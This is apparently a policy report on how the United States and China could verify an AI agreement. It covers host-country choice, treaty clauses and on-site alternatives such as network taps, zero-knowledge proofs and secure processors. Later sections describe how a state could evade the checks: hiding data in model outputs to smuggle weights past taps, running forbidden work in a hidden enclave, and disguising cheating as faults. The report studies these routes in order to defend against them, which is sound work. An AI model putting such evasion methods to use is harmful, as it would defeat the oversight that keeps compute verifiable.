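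Brazil's independence from Washington was tested in 2025, when the United States imposed tariffs of up to 50% on Brazilian goods and sanctioned a Supreme Court judge over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. China publicly backed Brazil against outside interference. The court convicted Bolsonaro despite the American pressure, and by the end of the year the United States had lifted the sanctions on the judge and many of the tariffs. Both sides would value a host that can resist such pressure, but American officials might hold the dispute against Brazil, and China could apply pressure of its own because it buys more than a quarter of Brazil's exports.

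The last two rows of the table are inferences, as neither government has stated a position on any of these hosts.

| | Switzerland | Singapore | UAE | Austria | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology alignment | No known Pax Silica signature; adopted EU sanctions on Russia | Signed both declarations | Signed both declarations | Tied to Pax Silica by the EU's signature | No known signature; BRICS member |
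| Trade and arms | Exposed to US tariffs; buys US weapons | China is largest goods partner; buys US aircraft | Trades with both; hosts US forces | Depends mostly on the EU | Sells heavily to China; flies Swedish fighters |
| Chips | Already runs over 10,000 Nvidia chips | Good access as a US partner | Large US-approved purchases | No special obstacle known | No special obstacle known |
| Power | Enough for checks; a pledge site would be a strain | Enough for checks; too little for a pledge site | Plentiful | Enough for checks | Plentiful |
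| Legal record | Long record; a general law on host privileges | Strong courts; fewer large organisations | Shorter record | Strongest existing model | Hosts a two-country inspection agency |
| Espionage | Crypto AG; spyware at talks | Serious recent attack | Has hacked foreign targets | Weak spying laws | US spied on its president, as leaks showed in 2013 |
| United States would accept? | Probably | Probably | Possibly, with limits on Chinese access | Probably | Doubtful |
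| China would accept? | Possibly, if it inspects everything | Doubtful, more so since November 2026 | Doubtful | Possibly, but EU sanctions count against it | Probably |

Switzerland looks like the best choice, mainly because both governments keep going there and, as far as is known, it has stayed out of the technology pacts. China's acceptance would be far from certain. Austria is a close second, and would be the better choice if the two governments cared more about the treaty's wording than about Austria's EU membership.

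The United States and China could test such guesses without making a public offer that the other might reject. They could borrow a method from arbitration, in which an outside official can send both parties the same list of candidates. Each party privately crosses out those it cannot accept and ranks the rest, and the official chooses from the names that remain on both lists. If the United States crossed out Brazil and the UAE, and China crossed out Singapore and the UAE, Switzerland and Austria would be left. Neither would have to explain why it objected to a country it trades with.

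### One host for each side

If no candidate were acceptable to both the United States and China, each could choose one country, as the two sides did in Korea. For example, the United States might choose Switzerland and China might choose Brazil. The United States and China would both inspect and guard each facility. The two facilities would receive the same encrypted files, run the same program and report their results separately.

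Hosting machines in two countries would make a result harder to falsify, because if A expected to fail a check, it would have to tamper with the machines in both countries to get a false pass. China would also have less reason to fear Swiss sanctions, because if it lost access to one building, it could still use the other.

A second site would also reveal honest mistakes. Suppose each site runs the same 50 checks a year and gets 1% of them wrong, for unrelated reasons. A single site would make an unnoticed error about once every two years. Two sites would disagree about once a year, revealing an error, and would both be wrong on the same check about once in 200 years. A flaw in the shared program or chips could still cause the same error at both.

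The weakness of this arrangement is that the facilities can disagree. If Switzerland's facility reports "fail" and Brazil's reports "pass", the United States and China can each believe the host they chose. A country that cheats only has to corrupt one site to create a stalemate, which may help it nearly as much as a false pass. The Korean commission had a similar problem, with two votes on each side.

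If a random fault caused the disagreement, repeating the check should settle it. A and B could use refereed delegation to settle a disputed recomputation, because both sites would have done the same work from the same files. Refereed delegation would not settle a disagreement between human assessors or a claim that one site's files never arrived.

The treaty could instead fix what a split result means, but either rule would favour one side. B could frame A by corrupting one site if a split counted as a failure, and A could avoid a failure in the same way if it counted as a pass. A fifth member, as India was in Korea, would break the tie, but A and B would then have to agree on a neutral country, which they had failed to do at the start.

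Paired hosts would also increase the risk of theft. To get a result from both sites, the United States and China would each have to send the weights of their best model to the host the other had chosen.

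## What would the hosting treaty have to say?

Lawyers for A, B and the host would probably start from existing agreements. Three good test cases are the Camp Zeist treaty, Estonia's data embassy agreement with Luxembourg, and the Netherlands' headquarters agreement with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the chemical weapons ban from The Hague. The OPCW's member states approved the headquarters agreement in May 1997 (OPCW 1997), and it follows the usual pattern for international bodies.

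Suppose A and B have each supplied 500 of the facility's 1,000 chips. Under the Camp Zeist terms, a Registrar would run the facility. Under the data embassy terms, A would be the guest state. Under the OPCW terms, a joint organisation with a director would run the facility.

### A creditor comes for the chips

A company to which A owes money wins a case in the host's courts, and a bailiff arrives to collect A's 500 chips.

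Under the Camp Zeist treaty, as published in Tractatenblad, the bailiff could not enter the premises or seize even private property there without the Registrar's consent. But the wider immunity in Article 8 covers only the court's own property, so chips that still belonged to A would lose their protection on the way to a repair shop. If B had chosen the Registrar, the Registrar might also allow A's creditors to seize the chips on the premises.

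The data embassy treaty, the *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), gives the guest state's own equipment immunity, so A's chips would be safe. If B's creditors tried to seize B's 500 chips instead, only the inviolability of the premises would protect them.

The OPCW agreement offers the best protection against the creditor. It protects whatever the organisation owns, holds or administers, wherever it is located, from seizure, attachment and injunctions. Under similar terms, a judge could not take the chips or order the facility to stop using them. As at Camp Zeist, no waiver of immunity can extend to seizing the organisation's property.

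In Switzerland, the claim might fail even without a treaty. According to the Swiss law firm LALIVE, courts there act against a foreign state only if the claim has a sufficient connection with Switzerland, and the state's assets in the country are not enough to establish one. A foreign bondholder would probably lose, but a Zurich builder whom A had not paid could pursue its claim.

### The security service asks to come in

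The host's security service suspects that B's guards are using aerials on the roof to intercept telephone calls and wants to search the building.

On the Camp Zeist terms, the Registrar could refuse entry, but the host could then invoke its open-ended right to protect national security. Article 19 also obliges the court to observe the host's security directives, so the service could more discreetly order the facility to switch off the aerials, without having to enter it. B could only ask for negotiations.

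Luxembourg kept no security exception in its agreement with Estonia, so the service would need A's approval. A might be glad to give it, since the search would embarrass B.

The OPCW agreement has no security exception either, and nobody may enter without the Director-General's permission. The Netherlands accepted this for a body that handles chemical samples, and a year later it also agreed to the broad exception in the Camp Zeist treaty.

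### One side leaves

While the facility is repeating a suspicious stretch of A's training run, A announces that it is withdrawing. It demands the return of its chips and every drive that holds its files. B replies that the files are evidence.

The Camp Zeist treaty provides for a final settlement of the bill between Britain and the Netherlands, but it has no rule on who receives the equipment.

Under the data embassy agreement, the host must return A's files and machines to A's representative, but no such rule covers B's 500 chips. Nothing prevents A, as a guest, from emptying its own room before the 24 months' notice ends.

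If a state leaves the chemical weapons treaty, the OPCW's agreement with the Netherlands stays in force, since only the OPCW and the Netherlands can end it, by mutual consent. The organisation keeps the equipment. That works for a body with 193 members, but if A left a body whose only other member was B, B would have sole control of the machines and of the drives holding A's files.

| Event | Camp Zeist treaty | Data embassy agreement | OPCW agreement |
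|---|---|---|---|
| A's creditor wants the chips | Safe inside, unless the Registrar consents | Safe, but B's chips would have weaker protection | Settled: the chips are safe |
| Security service wants to enter | Host can decide for itself | A alone decides | The director alone decides |
| A withdraws | No rule on equipment | A recovers its property; no rule for B's | The organisation keeps everything, and B controls it |

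In all three agreements, one person or government can consent on behalf of everybody inside. In a later Dutch agreement, which covers a UN and OPCW team investigating chemical attacks in Syria, the Head of the Office likewise decides who may enter (Tractatenblad, 2016). The three main agreements also give A no way to bring a claim against B, because none of them had to provide for two hostile partners in one building.

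No government or researcher appears to have published a hosting treaty for two such partners. The clauses below are therefore this report's own analysis, based on existing wording and the gaps identified above.

### Who owns the machines and who may enter

A joint body with legal personality should own the chips, while A and B keep ownership of their files. A's creditors would then have no claim to the chips. The treaty should copy the OPCW's words "held or administered" to cover rented equipment. The *Basic Texts* (2019) of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves the world's central banks, include a 1936 protocol that protects property other firms hold on the bank's behalf. The treaty could include a similar clause to cover a chip at a repair shop.

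Suppliers might object that they could never collect a debt from a body with legal immunity. Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007) partly addresses this by requiring the government to ensure that such a body provides a way to settle contract disputes. A deposit at a local bank, reserved for arbitration awards, would give suppliers more confidence that they would be paid.

Nobody from the host should enter the machine room without the consent of both A and B. Each would keep an officer on duty at all hours to give or refuse it. Either side could then block routine work, such as a delivery of spare fans, by not answering requests. Under BIS rules, a central bank may object to the BIS's operations in its market, but a governor who attends the meeting and does not vote against an operation counts as having agreed to it. The treaty could similarly treat 24 hours of silence as consent for routine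 matters. Entry by officials and the removal of data would always need explicit consent.

The treaty would need a separate rule for fire. The OPCW and Camp Zeist texts presume consent to entry only when the responsible official cannot be reached in time. With two officials, one might be reachable and refuse. It would be safer to let both sides cut the power and destroy their keys, which takes seconds, and then admit firefighters without asking anyone. An officer from each side would accompany them where this was safe. Somebody could still start a small fire to interrupt a check, but giving A or B a veto over a fire crew could lead to deaths, and few hosts would agree to it.

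The treaty probably wouldn't need a general security exception. Without one, the host could still plead necessity under the general law of state responsibility, but only if breaking the treaty was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. A nervous host might insist on more, in which case the treaty could let it expel a named person or silence a transmitter for seven days. The measure would then lapse unless arbitrators approved it. The host would still have no right to enter, seize anything or cut the power.

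The host would be accepting foreign guards in a building that it could not search. In return, it should get a clause like those in the OPCW agreement and the ICRC's *Agreement to determine the legal status of the Committee in Switzerland* (1993), which free the host from responsibility for what the institution does. If the Netherlands were the host, it might also have to give the OPCW any concession it made to the facility, because it promised the OPCW any better terms that it later gives another intergovernmental organisation.

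### Wiping data without destroying evidence

Harack and colleagues expect each side to want the right to wipe data, but existing treaties offer little guidance on how to limit that right. The owner of an archive can destroy it even if inviolability bars the host from touching it. A court would also not necessarily infer that missing evidence was damaging. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the International Court of Justice drew no adverse conclusion from this.

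The problem is smaller because the facility holds only copies. A has the originals at home, and B has the commitments that identify them. The treaty could therefore let A wipe its files at any time and for any reason, as long as it delivered the same files again within 30 days. If they did not arrive in time or did not match the commitments, the check would count as failed. A would have to keep the originals until a year after each result. This is harsh on an honest state that lost the originals in a fire, since it would fail too, but it could protect itself by keeping spare copies.

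A's duty to deliver again should apply no matter who caused the wipe. If an attack on the building excused A, it could pay someone to stage one. A wipe alone should not count as a failure, because B could then cut the feed from A's cameras to provoke a wipe. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar automatic rule for portable data centres, which would have to come in for inspection if they lost contact for longer than an agreed number of seconds.

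A could still use the right to gain time. If it wiped its files on day 28 of a 29-day check and took the full 30 days to replace them, the new check would finish 58 days late. The treaty could count a second wipe during the same check as a failure, unless arbitrators found that somebody else had caused it.

The facility could shorten the delay by saving its partial results under a scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, which locks data with keys from both sides so that neither can read it alone. They also mention a version in which neutral parties hold further keys. In an emergency, A would destroy its key inside the building, but it could later bring a copy from home and let the check resume.

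The right should also cover only a side's own secrets, meaning A's files and B's test questions. Neither side should be able to erase the door records, the approved program or the list of commitments, and both capitals could keep copies of them. It would be better to leave out any right to destroy the hardware itself, because A would be destroying chips that B had helped to pay for, and the host would not want incendiary devices in the building.

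### Power, chips and people

The OPCW's clause on supplies resembles the one for Camp Zeist and expressly covers "any means of communication". A treaty for a neutral facility should also require 30 days' warning of any planned interruption, so that a check already running could finish first and A would not mistake cable repairs for an attack. The facility would still need its own fuel, because the host could not fully guarantee supplies. Private companies may own the grid, and hospitals would come first in a severe shortage.

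The treaty needs promises about chips from A and B as well as from the host. Austria's agreement with the test ban organisation and the OPCW's agreement with its host lift only the host's own trade restrictions. Switzerland went slightly further in its 1946 agreement with the United Nations by offering its good offices to obtain the consent of other states, but that would not secure an American export licence. Before the facility opens, the United States should therefore license the original chips, a stock of spares, software updates, repair visits and the chips' eventual removal. China should do the same for any parts it controls.

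Spares already in the building would be more dependable than an advance export licence, because American regulations allow the government to revoke a licence without notice. The treaty could forbid revocation while a check was running, but Congress could override that promise with a later law.

Export controls also mean that China could hardly take home half of the advanced American chips when the arrangement ends. The chips could return to the United States or be shredded while both sides watch, and in either case China would be paid for its share. The OPCW's agreement contains a usable formula for tax purposes, under which computer equipment loses 10% of its original value every six months and reaches zero after five years. If 1,000 chips cost $40 million, they would be valued at $16 million after three years, and China's half would be $8 million.

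The OPCW text guarantees staff entry on much the same terms as Austria's agreement with the test ban organisation. The facility should also get visas in advance for its whole roster, including replacements. If the host rejected or expelled a staff member, it would have to admit a substitute before the staff member left, so that neither side's numbers fell below an agreed minimum.

Immunity should cover only official acts, and waiving it should require the consent of both A and B. The OPCW's senior officials receive full diplomatic immunity, which would be too generous here. Some of the guards and engineers would probably be intelligence officers, and the host would want to be able to prosecute any who spied on its government.

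### Disputes, departure and war

The OPCW agreement allows two months to appoint the first arbitrators and another two to choose the chairman. The tribunal's rules let it order temporary protection, but a 29-day check would be over long before anyone could ask for it. A and B should name three arbitrators when they sign, none of them from A, B or the host. One would always be on call and could freeze the situation for 14 days by ordering police to stay outside, electricity to be restored, or machines to stay where they are. A and B would also need the right to bring claims against each other.

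Both the United States and China have resisted international tribunals. The United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice in 1985, and China rejected the 2016 arbitration award on the South China Sea. The treaty should therefore list consequences that do not depend on anyone obeying an order. If A ignored an order, for example, a reserve site could open at once and B could stop sending its own files.

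The notice period for withdrawal has to be long enough to finish pending checks. Repeating all of A's declared run takes 174 days. If A wiped its files at the end, took 30 days to replace them and the facility started again, the result would arrive after 378 days. A notice period of 13 months would cover that, but the host should give two years so that A and B have time to build elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. A state that withdraws in a crisis may not wait out the notice period. But if checks opened before the notice had to continue, and a refusal to supply files counted as a failure, A could not escape a bad result by withdrawing.

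The treaty should also say what happens if A and B go to war, since war does not automatically end a treaty. The 1930 charter of the BIS protects the bank's property and the deposits entrusted to it "in time of peace and in time of war". China signed the related protocol in December 1997, according to the list of parties to the *Protocol regarding the Immunities of the Bank of International Settlements* (1936). It has therefore accepted wartime immunity for a bank's assets, though not for anything like an AI model.

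The bank stayed open during the Second World War, although its members' countries were fighting each other. Britain's chancellor told parliament that the bank's American president followed "a strict policy of neutrality" (Hansard, 1942). Germany still benefited from the bank. In 1939 it used the bank to gain control of the Czech national bank's assets, and during the war it sold the bank looted gold while British officials sat on the board, according to Wylie, in *Gold looting by Germany was ignored*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mystery of Nazi Gold Lingers* reports that four tons of looted gold went back to its owners after the war.

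If the facility kept operating during an armed conflict between A and B, it could likewise end up serving whichever side abused it more, so it would be better to close it. Once either side notified the host of the conflict, both would destroy their keys, the host would seal the machine room, and nobody could use or seize the machines until A and B jointly asked to reopen it. This would end verification just when B most feared a forbidden model, but neither state is likely to send its weights abroad while fighting the other.

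### Who should sign

If the host and a new organisation were the only signatories, they could use a familiar form of treaty and finish quickly. The host's duties would be clear, but A and B would not be parties. The clauses on export licences and sanctions would therefore not bind A and B, the states that could break them, so those clauses would have to go into the separate treaty that created the organisation.

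The BIS is a better model. In January 1930, Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan signed a convention with Switzerland, little more than a decade after most of them had fought on opposite sides of a world war. Switzerland promised to grant the bank a charter with the force of law, and not to repeal or change it without the other governments' agreement. The bank's statutes prevail over any present or future Swiss law that conflicts with them. Switzerland and the bank settled the practical details in a separate headquarters agreement in 1987.

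A, B and the host could copy this arrangement, with one treaty among the three states and a detailed agreement between the host and the joint body. They would need to add a procedure for disputes between A and B, because the 1930 convention sends disputes between Switzerland and the other governments to arbitration but has no procedure for disputes among those governments.

A three-state treaty would be slower. In the United States, it would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, unless it were made as a less formal executive agreement, which a later president could abandon more easily. Switzerland first joined the BIS convention for only 15 years, because joining for as long as the bank existed would have required the assent of the Swiss people. A and B could also start with a fixed term, as long as it could not expire during a check.

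### What a Security Council resolution could add

A hosting treaty binds only the states that sign it. A binding Security Council resolution, like the one for the Lockerbie trial, could place duties on every other UN member, such as allowing the sale of spare parts. Under the UN Charter, these duties prevail over obligations in other treaties, which might help a host such as Austria if its neighbours wanted to sanction one of the rivals.

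The United States and China could each veto a binding UN Security Council resolution, even in a dispute with each other, because the Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain only when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement. They could therefore get a binding resolution only if both wanted one, which is most likely when they sign the treaty.

The Security Council resolution should also have no expiry date. In 2015 the Council created a team to investigate chemical attacks in Syria, and the team had to close in November 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. If a resolution stayed in force until the Council voted to end it, either rival could veto its termination.

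The Council set up a similar mechanism in 2015 to support the nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. A and B could agree in advance to some automatic penalty for blocking a check. But Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions on Iran, and a great power targeted by a penalty would be even freer to ignore it.

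## Could the check be done without a neutral host?

Even with a neutral facility, A and B would have to let each other's equipment into their data centres. In Harack and colleagues' design, B's experts examine the hardware that produces A's commitments, and inspectors visit A's building. If B trusts the hardware and the inspections, the neutral country adds only a place to repeat the work. If the work could be repeated inside A's own data centre, A's weights would never cross a border, nobody could pressure a host country to stop a check, and A and B would need little of the hosting treaty.

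### Re-running the work on A's own site

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system of this kind. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in June to invite criticism.

The system records everything and checks samples later. Devices called network taps sit on the cables that connect a group of A's machines to the outside world. They hash the passing traffic and send B only the hashes. A keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. A and B each note when a hash arrives. The taps do not add the time, because a device could hide a message in the last digits of a timestamp.

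B later picks some hashes at random, and A must produce the data behind them. The data go into a sealed room on A's site that holds at least three small clusters of computers from separate supply chains. A trusts one cluster, B trusts another and a third party trusts the third. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the work was allowed. A result leaves the room only if all the clusters agree. Cankaya thinks three server racks might be enough.

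The number of checks B needs to detect a given share of false records does not depend on the size of A's data centre. If a share p of A's records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 3,000 checks, B has a 95% chance of catching A if 0.1% of the records are false. But if A has a million chips of the speed assumed earlier, 0.1% of them could complete a run at the 10²⁵-operation limit in 289 days, so B might want many more checks.

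That is feasible for inference, where one check can mean repeating a single reply to a user. Training is harder to check. If A's declared run has 1,000 intervals, each takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, and a rack of 72 chips would need 2.4 days to repeat one. Ten intervals would take 24 days, and 3,000 checks of that size would be impractical.

Training also produces heavy traffic between A's own machines, which taps at the data centre's outer edge don't capture. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the upfront cost of taps at the edge would be less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, but expects that taps inside it would have to be built up gradually.

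### Why not build a chip that both sides trust?

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make processors that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding any circuits, and even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

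In Cankaya's alternative, each side trusts only its own computers, and what passes between them is controlled by parts simple enough to inspect. One such part is an optical splitter, made by fusing strands of glass fibre so that light from one cable continues into two. When B's tap sends out a hash, a splitter gives A the same signal. A computes the hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that B's device has sent nothing else.

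B's device might still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light. To remove any such message, A converts the signal to electricity and back to light before it leaves. B can use a second splitter to confirm that A has not altered the hash.

The two sides also do not have to trust the fast AI chips in the sealed room. A small, simple computer gives the chips the inputs but not the result that A claimed. A sabotaged chip could hardly fake a match without that result to copy.

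The clusters can agree exactly only if they reproduce the rounding of A's original chips. Cankaya would have A record the chip type, software versions, how it divided the work and how many requests it processed together, so that other hardware could imitate the rounding. A would not have to use slower software, as it would with Arun and colleagues' library. Cankaya has demonstrated this for inference on a model with 4 billion weights, a much smaller task than repeating a frontier training run. The software used was not yet optimised for speed.

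### What the fingerprinting paper built

The taps are still a proposal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four others, gives a design and cost estimates but reports no hardware. A simulation written in Python handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Earlier devices have removed hidden messages from traffic at that speed, but their designers assumed a single owner whom everyone trusted.

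The storage looks affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 chips serving users, the paper estimates that A would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and better data management could greatly reduce it.

Hashes can reveal A's output if each one covers too few tokens. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, B could hash every possible token in advance and look up A's output. The paper's remedy is to hash at least ten tokens together.

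A more serious problem is that A could smuggle information out in the replies. If re-running tolerates small rounding differences, A can choose between almost equally likely words and so hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. With 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that is 40 million bits a second. A could therefore train a forbidden model inside the monitored perimeter and send it out past the taps. If the model had 100 billion weights of 32 bits each, this would take about 22 hours. This worst-case estimate assumes that A controls every reply, and exact re-running should prevent most of the leakage.

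The design also assumes that guards and sensors stop A from using any other route, such as a hidden radio or signals in the power lines. The paper leaves that problem to others.

### Proving a computation without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for the sealed room. It is a file that A can use to convince B that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing A's private inputs. A makes the proof on its own machines, and B checks it at home, with no inspectors, shared computers or host.

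The main objection to the method has been the computing time it needs, but that is falling fast. Cankaya treats the method as a fallback and bases the time estimates on an older system, zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of work by a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 3,000 checks would keep one chip busy for 28 days.

*Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) describes much faster systems. Sable proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one chip, which is 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself takes. However, it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights.

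FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic, does hide the weights. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion, at about 111 tokens a second on one chip. Checking 3,000 stretches of 1,024 tokens each would take under eight hours. Anthropic has proved the method secure in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, but has only tested, not proved, the software that implements it. By default, each proof checks only the next token after the stretch, and one commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a commitment without this limit.

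These systems prove inference, whereas A's claim is about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion weights. At that size, proving a sample of 512 tokens takes 130.6 seconds. A's run used 10 trillion tokens, or about 20 billion such samples, so B could ask for proofs of only a tiny fraction of them. Committing to the weights appears to take about another two minutes per billion weights, which would mean around four hours for each snapshot of A's model.

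Sable and FlashProve also prove statements about whole numbers, so each replaces the original model with a whole-number version. The most likely next token in Sable's version matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. B learns little from a proof about a whole-number version unless A actually runs that version. Reproducing a chip's ordinary rounding inside a proof would solve this, but Cankaya describes how to do so as an open problem.

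Like recomputation, a proof cannot reveal work that A never declared, so B would still want taps, guards and a count of A's chips.

### Secure areas in processors

The confidential computing described earlier runs programs in a sealed area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. When a program starts there, the chip signs a hash of it with a key that traces back to one the manufacturer built in, so someone far away can check which program started.

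*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues for using trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are secure areas of a processor, in AI agreements. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to keep users' data private from the companies themselves, so firms have a commercial reason to improve them. B could run much the same check as a customer's phone does.

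The weakness is the need to trust the manufacturer. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can sign a report for any program without having the chip. The companies at the top of this chain of certification, AMD, Intel and Nvidia, are all American. China would have to believe that none of them would help the US government forge a report, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

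A also owns the machines, and Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for a state to extract keys by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory. A could also run an approved program in one sealed area of a chip and a forbidden program in another, and B would see only the report from the first. If A hid 1% of the work of a million chips this way, it could perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

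A neutral facility would use the same kinds of chip, so moving abroad would not remove the need to trust the manufacturer. But the move would make physical attacks harder, because A would have to get past guards from both sides. The facility could also copy Cankaya's use of several clusters that check one another.

### Five points of comparison

| | Re-running on A's site | Zero-knowledge proofs | Secure processors | Neutral facility |
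|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of secrets | A's files stay at home but enter B's machines | A's files stay hidden, but A sees B's test questions | Both sides' files are safe unless the owner or chipmaker breaks in | A's files go abroad |
| Risk of tampering | A controls the building; B relies on guards and cross-checks | Very low for the proof itself | High if the owner is a state | Neither rival controls the building, but the host could interfere |
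| Time to build | Months at best; important parts are unbuilt | Fast for some inference; early for training | On sale, but weak across large clusters | Building could start soon, but needs a treaty |
| Dependence on a third government | Small: a third party trusts one cluster | None | None, unless the chips come from a third country | Heavy |
| If one side leaves | A keeps the room and B keeps the hashes | Each keeps its own machines, and old proofs stay valid | A keeps the machines and B keeps past reports | The host holds the machines and B keeps the commitments |

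Zero-knowledge proofs do best on most of these points, and would be the obvious choice if they worked for frontier training. Until they do, the main options are A's site and a neutral one. A's site protects secrets better and limits dependence more, while a neutral site is better protected against tampering.

The last row matters less than it might seem, because A and B check each other. If A left the agreement and seized B's cluster, B could seize the one that A had placed in B's data centre. Each side would lose a few racks, whereas at a neutral facility they could lose a thousand chips or more and might argue for years over who owned them.

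### When A is the host

On-site checking still has a host, which is A. A could stop a check in any way that a third country could, such as by refusing visas or cutting the power. A also has a motive to do so whenever it expects to fail the check, whereas a third country would usually act only if someone pressed it to.

Cankaya answers that A wants to cheat without anyone noticing. If A locks out inspectors or cuts a cable, B learns that something is wrong. A file that is missing or does not match its hash immediately counts as a failure. This argument is persuasive for open obstruction but weaker for small faults, because a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a stray particle that flipped a bit. Cankaya accepts that A could pass off cheating as a malfunction. A could also practise an attack in secret on a copy of the equipment.

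Either side could also abuse the rule that all the clusters must agree. If A's cluster reports a different answer, no result leaves the room, so A can block a finding against itself. B's cluster could disagree on purpose to send B one bit of secret information. Cankaya would limit how many such faults each side may have before they raise suspicion. A disagreement leads to an "investigation", which the draft deliberately leaves undefined. The third cluster does not get a casting vote. If it did, A and B would have to choose a third party whose judgment both accepted, much as they would have to choose a host.

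A also has reason to dislike the arrangement if it owns many data centres. Each would need a sealed room containing B's computers, and every room would be another place where secrets could leak. Cankaya therefore mentions that sites could share a smaller number of rooms, to which A would send its files securely. If A has to send its files off-site anyway, a room in a third country becomes easier to justify.

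### Disputes that would still need a third place

Routine checks on A's own records do not appear to need a third country, but a neutral site would be useful in four kinds of dispute.

One is a lasting disagreement between the clusters. Refereed delegation could narrow it to a single operation. If that operation were the matrix product in the earlier example, and one matrix held A's weights, that matrix would contain about 67 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model. A might agree to send that many to a small computer in Geneva.

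Another case is a claim that someone has altered the equipment. Cankaya wants the optical parts to be easy to remove so that specialists can take them to a laboratory, possibly for tests that destroy them. Neither side would accept a finding from the other's laboratory.

The third concerns B's secret tests. In the on-site design, all the clusters, including the one A trusts, are in A's building and receive the same inputs. With a zero-knowledge proof, A would have to run the tests itself. To keep the tests secret from A, B needs a room that A does not control.

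The fourth is a dispute over meaning, such as whether a series of requests amounted to planning a cyberattack. Repeating the computation cannot settle that. Human assessors might have to read A's files, and both A and B would care where the assessors worked and who could pressure them.

A neutral site that handled only these disputes could be far smaller than one that handled every check. The 72-chip rack that repeats one disputed interval in 2.4 days would draw about 108 kilowatts at the rate assumed earlier, compared with 1.5 megawatts for 1,000 chips. The host would also have less leverage, since routine checks would continue if it closed the site. But A would have to send its most sensitive files abroad just when it was under suspicion, so it would need to agree to this before any dispute began.
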